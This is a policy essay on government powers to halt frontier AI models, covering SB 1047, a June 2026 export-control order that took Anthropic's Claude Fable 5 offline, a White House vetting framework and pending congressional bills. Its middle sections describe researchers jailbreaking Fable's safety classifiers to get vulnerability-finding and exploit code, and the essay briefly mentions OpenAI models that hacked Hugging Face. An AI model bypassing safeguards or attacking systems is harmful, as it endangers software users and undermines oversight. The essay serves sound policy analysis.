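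A California Assembly committee proposed ending the division's independence by putting it under a new Board of Frontier Models, and the amended text on LegiScan included both the division and the board. In August 2024 legislators removed the division from the bill but kept the board and enlarged it from five members to nine.

The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. So the bill guaranteed the AI safety field one of the nine seats, which an elected governor would have filled. The bill barred members from having a financial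 interest in a company the board regulated.

The board's main power was to veto regulations, but it could not stop a model. The state's Government Operations Agency would write rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should work, and the rules would take effect only if the board approved them.

SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The developer would have judged that risk first, without needing an official's agreement. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the state's elected attorney general could have challenged that judgement in a civil action, and a judge could have ordered the company to stop after the attorney general had argued for the order in public. According to CIO Dive, the penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety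 would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

This arrangement would still have given officials some indirect influence over releases. Developers would have had to consider the agency's guidance, and a company that ignored it would have had a harder time convincing a judge it had acted reasonably. Chilson's complaint about vague wording is fair here, because nobody knew how a court would interpret "unreasonable risk" in a case about AI. But judges routinely interpret words like that in negligence cases, and neither the sponsors nor the board would have had the final say on their meaning.

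### The Gray Swan complaint and the companies' lobbying

In July 2024 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, publicly launched Gray Swan, a company that sold tools for assessing the risks of AI systems. The online publication Pirate Wires and other critics objected that he stood to profit from SB 1047 because it would force developers to pay for audits. Hendrycks fits Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists much better than the grant-funded researchers Marc Andreessen complained about, because he was promoting a law that could create customers for his own company.

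Hendrycks responded by giving up his equity in Gray Swan. He said he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own stakes. That was a good answer to the charge that he backed the bill for financial gain, though it would have been better to do so before campaigning for it, or to stay out of the company. The bill's safeguards also had a gap, because they barred board members from having a stake in the companies they regulated but set no similar limit on the people who had helped write the rules.

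Most of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. The opposition from most big developers is evidence that the bill was not their scheme to shut out competitors.

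In July, Anthropic asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted much of what it asked for, and Dario Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that the bill would have regulated thus helped remove the regulator that the bill's sponsors had proposed. That gave critics who feared regulatory capture some reason to worry, although most of them also wanted the weaker regulator that resulted.

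Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He accepted that AI posed serious risks but wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected to the bill's scope and did not accuse its sponsors of seeking power. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the duty to disclose safety plans and incidents, protected whistleblowers and dropped SB 1047's board.

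### What the two texts say about advocates' power

| | CAIP's 2024 draft | SB 1047, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | A panel of three agency officials | The developer, unless a court intervenes |
| Who chooses the officials | The president nominates the administrator, who appoints the panels | The governor and legislative leaders choose the board; voters elect the attorney general |
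| What they can stop | Training, release, possession of weights and use of hardware | The board can stop only regulations; a court can halt a model |
| Who can overrule them | An appeals board and the courts, with limits on reviewing stricter rules | Higher courts, and the legislature by changing the law |
| What happened | Nobody introduced it in Congress | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |

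CAIP's draft supports the fear that advocates want a regulator with very wide discretion. It left the most important standards to the agency and made them easier to tighten than to loosen, so much would have depended on who ran the agency.

Neither draft supports the fear that advocates were trying to put themselves in office. CAIP left the top appointment to the president and the Senate, so a president hostile to AI safety could have chosen an administrator who approved everything. Robins likewise thought the draft relied heavily on officials who embraced its purpose. SB 1047 supports the fear even less, since its sponsors would have had to convince a judge like anyone else.

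The bills differ partly because of how far each one got. CAIP wrote its draft alone and never had to win a vote, while SB 1047 went through months of committee hearings and lobbying that steadily reduced its regulator's power. Ordinary politics might limit advocates less after an AI disaster, when legislators would want to act within days and might pass whatever complete bill was available. CAIP's former employee writes that its work in Congress had positioned it "well for a critical moment", so such bills deserve scrutiny even when they have no chance of passing.

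## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Neither of those bills became law, but on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 offline, three days after its release. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

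### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests for help with hacking. The company said at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round the safeguards. It had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said it had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected.

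A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before launch. Participation was voluntary, and officials had not yet worked out the details. The order expressly rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as Elizabeth Nolan Brown notes in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*.

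On the Thursday evening, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to harm the company. Nolan reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself, and that the government may have asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

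Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened on Friday. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. A senior White House official said the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Officials also said they had trouble reaching Dario Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic denied this, and so did Ashlee Vance, a journalist who was at the company's headquarters that day.

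Amodei spoke to senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow, asked for more time and information, and did not agree to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm nobody could use either model.

The letter came nearly three hours after the 90 minutes had run out, so officials may well have kept asking in the meantime. But by Anthropic's account, they still had not shown the company the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thinks the demand was unjustified, but that Anthropic should still have complied first and argued afterwards. He guesses that Amodei would have given in if anyone had told him plainly that an export order was coming that day.

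### Why a rule about nationality stopped the model for everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report. The letter did not tell Anthropic to withdraw the models. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The requirement therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, a customer in Paris and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

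The order took effect immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that export controls were designed for goods that officials can trace by serial number, and an online service has no equivalent.

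The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters are quick to issue because the department does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

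Law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged the legal basis plausible but untested in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more skeptical. One regulation the letter cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That is an odd basis for a rule that also applied to Canadians. The letter also didn't explain how military intelligence could use the models.

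It is also unclear whether using an AI model counts as exporting it. A customer who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

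The department could have replied that a foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, so access might eventually give away the technology. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer which helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if the model's safeguards were unreliable, which the two sides disagreed about.

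Nobody tested these arguments in court. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the department that had issued the order would decide the application. Since the department's letter gave no reasons, the company could only guess what would satisfy it. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, what criteria he would use to lift the restriction, and who would decide. They also asked, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had skipped a notice process that the statute requires. On 23 June, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane.

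Anthropic's only recourse was to sue. Even CAIP's licensing bill would normally have set a deadline for the decision and let a company go to an appeals board before any lawsuit.

### What Amazon had found

The government's case, as David Sacks put it, was that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic cared more about keeping a consumer product on sale than about safety. The fear was reasonable. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and a serious hole in Fable's safeguards would have given anyone with an account the same abilities. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

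Anthropic's account is much more detailed. According to its post of 30 June, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these tests are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from the jailbreak that other models could not already provide.

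Nearly all the technical evidence that became public came from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and badly needed the model back. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it, and it contained no evidence. But Anthropic's main claim is easy to check by running the same prompts on other models, so Amazon or the government could have quickly disproved it if it was false. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that network defenders ask every day.

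Other security specialists agreed with her. In an open letter, a group led by Alex Stamos argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it. But Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the order and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to the law firm Steptoe.

On the public evidence, the order looks like a false refusal, the mistake of blocking a product that is safe enough. Officials may have had secret evidence that would change this assessment. But they let Fable return after Anthropic fixed one narrow problem, which would be strange if they had found a general way to turn the model into a weapon.

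### The negotiations and the terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick during the talks that followed. Amodei stayed in the background, and people familiar with the talks said this reduced the friction, according to Fortune (2026).

Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that his letter mentioned "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide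 on 1 July, after almost three weeks offline.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a shutdown.

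The company also promised to give officials early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to lend staff to help test them. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic was already doing some of this, and it is not clear which promises the government had demanded. But the promises go far beyond repairing one flaw, and Anthropic was in a weak position to bargain. It was about to list its shares, and, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, investors had to consider whether the government would switch its product off again.

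### Retaliation or haste

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. After the company's dispute with Pete Hegseth in February, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its products. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the label, rejecting what she called "the Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it. The day after the export order, Hegseth posted that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. An administration official told Axios that the company had "screwed us", and others were annoyed that it had consulted a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat". The government did not issue similar orders to companies whose models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's tests.

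There is also evidence against this explanation. Amazon and other companies raised the alarm, not Anthropic's enemies in government. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the department lifted the controls fairly quickly. Two weeks after the order, the administration also restricted a new model from OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon. However, it did so by request and before the model's release.

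Retaliation was probably not the whole motive. It seems more likely that officials were frightened by a warning they couldn't easily assess and had little patience with a company they already disliked. Outsiders can't be sure of the motive because the government never published its reasons. This secrecy hurt the administration as well as Anthropic, because publishing the reasons would have been the administration's best defence if it had acted in good faith.

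The best argument for the order is that officials could not safely wait. If Sacks had been right about the jailbreak, even a week-long hearing would have given criminals and foreign governments a week with a powerful hacking tool. The company's confidence would have been a poor reason to delay, because a developer has a lot to lose by admitting that its model is dangerous. Mowshowitz, who thought this order a serious mistake, expects that a company will one day insist that everything is fine and be very wrong. In that case, an authority that had to prove its case before acting would act too late.

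But urgency justifies only the first few days, not an order that ran "until further notice" or the fact that members of Congress were still asking for the evidence a week later. Officials could also have consulted the government's own specialists on the Friday. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that early reports mentioned only senior White House officials and gave no sign that experts from CAISI or the National Security Agency (NSA) had taken part. Those experts may have been involved without the press finding out. If not, the administration made a technical judgement without the specialists it employs for that purpose, some of whom came from the AI safety field.

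### Anthropic's position on the power to block

Anthropic supported a limited government veto. Earlier in June, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company again supported a power to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

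Amodei published his conditions for a veto before the order, so he didn't invent them to get out of it. This counts against the conclusion that Anthropic supports vetoes only until one is used against it. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that the government could claim to have met part of his test, since hacking was on his list and the warning had come from an outside company. But the order lacked a fair procedure and any protection against favouritism.

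Some critics doubt that any procedure could provide this. Elizabeth Nolan Brown calls it naive to expect Congress to write neutral rules for such a power, because whoever holds it will be tempted to use it politically. She quotes Adam Thierer, who said Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" but still called the order "truly outrageous". Thierer's first point has some merit. Sacks complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and more or less announced that he had built a cyberweapon. Safety advocates helped persuade officials that frontier models were dangerous, but then had no say in what officials did about it.

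Political appointees used the veto against a company run by safety advocates. Mowshowitz says the action went far beyond what advocates had dared to propose, with very rare exceptions. The emergency powers CAIP proposed were one of those exceptions. Keeping advocates out of office would not have prevented the order, because officials who had never campaigned for the power already held it. We can learn little from the case about how an advocate would have used the same power, since an advocate might have asked for the technical evidence first or been even quicker to halt the model.

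### How the administration has cleared models since

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI said it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI did this at the administration's request and said such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model more widely in July. That month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a republished CNBC report, described officials choosing which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. But Lutnick had written publicly when Fable 5 returned that the government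 had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that Trump's June order had called for, and the companies it invited to the White House agreed to it. Officials from several parts of the government review a model before its release. The companies must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests and a classified threshold. The plan exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

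The June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, so a company could ignore the framework without violating the order. But since Fable was taken offline, every developer knows that the Commerce Department can stop a model in an evening. An administration official said in June that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, and a person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel they had to follow the voluntary scheme. In practice, the government's power to clear models rests on the companies' agreement and the threat of another export order. No court has examined whether such an order is legal. Some members of Congress now want to write a power to block models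 into law.

Because the system is informal, courts have little to review, and the public may never learn that officials asked a company to wait. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework is not classified, but an official said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

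A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the rules and that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. The administration's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Yet the administration gave the largest companies, including Anthropic, a private look at the rules, while a smaller developer could not find out whether its next model would be covered.

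## The bills before Congress at the end of 2026

The Trump administration began clearing frontier models in 2026, though no law required it to. By early December, members of Congress had published three bills that would create a statutory power to block dangerous models. Neither chamber had passed any of them.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the text of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December, according to Beyer's statement on Targeted News Service. It is a discussion draft, so the sponsors expect to change it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to another release on Targeted News Service. The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of a bill she introduced in July with a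 Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte.

### Three ways to block a model

Each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block the dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies authorised to test AI models or companies against safety standards. SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

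| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government |
| On what grounds | Unacceptable danger; for an emergency halt, "serious and immediate danger" | The model lacks approval | The model is dangerous, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
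| What else they can limit | How fast capabilities grow, and what goes into developing them | | |

Of the three bills, only MONITOR amounts to full licensing, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although a company could challenge a formal refusal in court.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. Without binding standards, an official would have less to measure a model against, and a company would have less to aim at. The July version did define its terms. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk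 of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below human extinction, but the definition still gives an official no grounds to block a model because it might put people out of work or spread political falsehoods.

SAFE would require models to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. How much the choice of secretary mattered would depend on how precise the standards were.

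The president nominates the Commerce Secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the secretary at any time. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline. The department never published the evidence for that decision. Advocates who support these bills are therefore asking Congress to give clearer powers to that department and, for now, to Lutnick.

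### SAFE's power to slow AI down

The SAFE draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, demand the most of companies. CAISI could make them specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say these powers would be enough to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people. They call SAFE the first bill to address this directly.

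Limits on capabilities would be hard to enforce. Suppose CAISI allowed the length of software task that a company's models can finish to double only once every six months. A company can't be sure how capable a model will be before training it, and models that stayed within the software limit might still improve very quickly at biology. Inputs such as computing power are easier to check, but limits on them go out of date as methods improve. A workable rule would probably need to limit both capabilities and inputs.

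According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track the extent to which AI systems do their own research and let federal evaluators ask companies for internal figures. The bill would produce much of the information that a speed limit requires. Congress could pass it first and decide on the limit later.

The SAFE draft's emergency halt orders work differently from these limits. Rep. Sara Jacobs called them "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The secretary would get this authority almost as soon as the bill became law. Most other measures would start 18 months later, a delay Hashim considers the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

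The delay also means that for a year and a half the secretary could halt a model before most of the rest of the system was running. Without working evaluators, the secretary could easily issue another hasty order like the one against Fable. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the secretary to get a written assessment from CAISI before an order or within a few days of one.

If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028, four months before the next president takes office. President Trump has rejected a coordinated slowdown, so the first official to seriously use the power to limit growth might well work for his successor.

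The power to limit growth is the broadest in the three bills, and it comes closest to the decisive influence that critics fear. It could restrain every frontier company at once, before anyone had found a particular danger, whereas a refusal affects only one model. Slowing AI somewhat would do modest economic harm if AI adds as little to GDP as the Dallas Fed expects, but if it becomes as important as Jack Clark and Marc Andreessen expect, CAISI would be helping to determine how fast the whole economy grows.

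Even then, CAISI's influence would have limits, because businesses often take years to make full use of the technology they already have. The closest comparison is the Federal Reserve, whose unelected officials set interest rates that affect every borrower. The Fed has great power over the economy but can't tell a bank whom to hire or a family what to buy. CAISI would similarly have great influence over the pace of AI but little say over how people used it.

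Safety advocates would have no legal right to this power, because CAISI is part of a department that answers to the president. But a secretary with no background in AI would depend on CAISI's staff, some of whom might come from the safety field, to say what counted as a fast rate of growth.

### What safety organisations would get

MONITOR and FRONTIER offer safety organisations their clearest opening, because both need private testers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing such testers rather than leaving the work to CAISI, on the grounds that nobody has yet developed the tests. It attributes the strongest independent work to a few small groups, and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If Congress created this market, those groups would be obvious early candidates. They would supply evidence and could not give orders,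 but an official who ignored a warning from an authorised tester would take a considerable political risk.

SAFE, the strongest of the bills, would give private safety groups a smaller part in testing because government staff would do the evaluations. Safety specialists could take those jobs, but a superior could overrule or dismiss them. The groups have had some influence on the text. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking input from "experts and safety leaders". This is ordinary practice in Congress, and it gave advocates a say before any vote but no formal role afterwards.

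Federal ethics law would apply to the government evaluators regardless of what the bills added. It is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a firm with which they are negotiating for a job. This would rule out an evaluator who owned a lot of Anthropic shares, or one who was discussing a job at OpenAI while testing its model, but not one who had spent ten years campaigning for a pause. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials away from matters involving a recent employer, but a campaign group is seldom a party to the evaluation of a model.

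CAIP's draft had the same gap. The gap is hard to close fairly because a rule against strong opinions about AI would exclude most people who know much about it. Requiring disclosure of past employers and funders would be more practical, and the requirement should cover people from both AI companies and safety groups.

### Who supports the bills

The groups behind SB 1047 were well represented among the twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate in September asking for government-set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode signed the letter, which ARI published, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the New York legislator Alex Bores signed as individuals. The signatories also asked Congress to leave states free to go beyond the federal rules. They did not say who should run the regulator or ask for a role for themselves.

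SAFE comes closest to what the letter asked for because it includes government standards, required evaluations and freedom for the states. MONITOR goes beyond the letter by requiring a licence. FRONTIER falls short because it has no binding standards.

State laws have been the hardest part of the negotiations. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such a deal. LawAI, a legal research group, says that news of Mythos's hacking abilities led Trahan to support the bill.

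The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By December none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That pleased advocates, but it removed what many Republicans and AI companies had wanted in return for federal rules. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills.

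A separate negotiation in the Senate kept the older bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for AI developers and a government power to block unsafe models. Their bill would have overridden state laws. They had not settled how much power the government would hold, and people involved disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

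Some support for a veto has little to do with the safety movement. Members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. They cited the OpenAI models that had hacked Hugging Face. Schiff was persuaded more gradually. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he writes that he is "far from an expert" but has been hearing about an existential threat for years. He compares AI with social media, which he says Congress failed to regulate. His account fits the idea that advocates gain influence by explaining the danger early, but he names companies and researchers among those who taught him.

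None of the three bills would create the single national rulebook that Leading the Future wants, and libertarian critics such as Adam Thierer object to the regulatory veto itself. Democrats will control Congress from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto what passes. The final bill will therefore probably need substantial Republican support, and limiting states' freedom to regulate AI is an obvious concession to offer in return.

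### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine, and a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July FRONTIER Act used nearly the same figures, but its definition covered "material" risks and did not require them to be imminent. The difference could be important because a model that gradually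 makes it easier to build a biological weapon may be very dangerous without posing an imminent risk.

Private evaluators who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. To stop the model, the department would have had to ask a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

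Advocates were furious about the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it told the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. This is slightly overstated, because the court would first have had to find an imminent risk of serious harm. Calvin's other complaint is harder to answer. The draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so it might have left fewer ways to halt a dangerous model than existing law does.

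Hashim also criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and for never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards. Congress would have had to pass another law whenever the rules fell behind the technology. He considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

After the Fable order, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company became more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. The draft would have protected both Anthropic and a reckless competitor from another Lutnick letter.

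Requiring a court order would not necessarily make the response too slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so when they believe harm is imminent. But the government would have to persuade a judge with no training in AI while the company's experts argued the other side. Under the Senate negotiators' plan, the government would block the model first, and the company would then have to sue. This approach suits an emergency better because the model stays offline during the dispute, but it is riskier for a company that has done nothing wrong.

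*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes within four days of the leak. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough". The episode counts against the view that Anthropic and the safety groups are pursuing a single plan for power, because the company run by safety advocates proposed a very weak veto and the advocates outside it attacked the proposal in public. But it fits the fear of regulatory capture, because a company was quietly drafting the rules for its own regulator.

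### What a court could undo

A new regulator in the Commerce Department would be subject to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 unless Congress exempted it. Under that law, a company can ask a federal court to set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or exceeds the agency's legal powers. Judges look at the reasons and evidence the agency had when it decided, so an unexplained order would be hard to defend. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from this review, which made Anthropic's position in June weaker than it would have been under an ordinary regulatory statute.

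Even a company that won in court might not be able to release its model quickly. Judges often send a faulty decision back to the agency, which can reach the same result with better reasons. A court can suspend an order while the case continues, but it may hesitate when officials warn of an attack. A six-month delay might cost a company most of the value of a frontier model, even if the company eventually won.

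For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law as long as the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. If a statute covered "frontier models" and the agency tried to stretch the term to include small specialised ones, a judge would no longer have to defer to the agency's reading.

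*Loper Bright* matters less when the dispute is about facts. Courts have long been cautious about overruling agencies' scientific predictions, and in a 1983 case about nuclear waste the Supreme Court said judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency works at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* left that principle in place and accepted that Congress may leave a matter to an agency's discretion. So courts are now better placed to stop a regulator from expanding its authority than to correct its misjudgments about a model. Anthropic's draft would have gone much further by removing deference on factual questions too.

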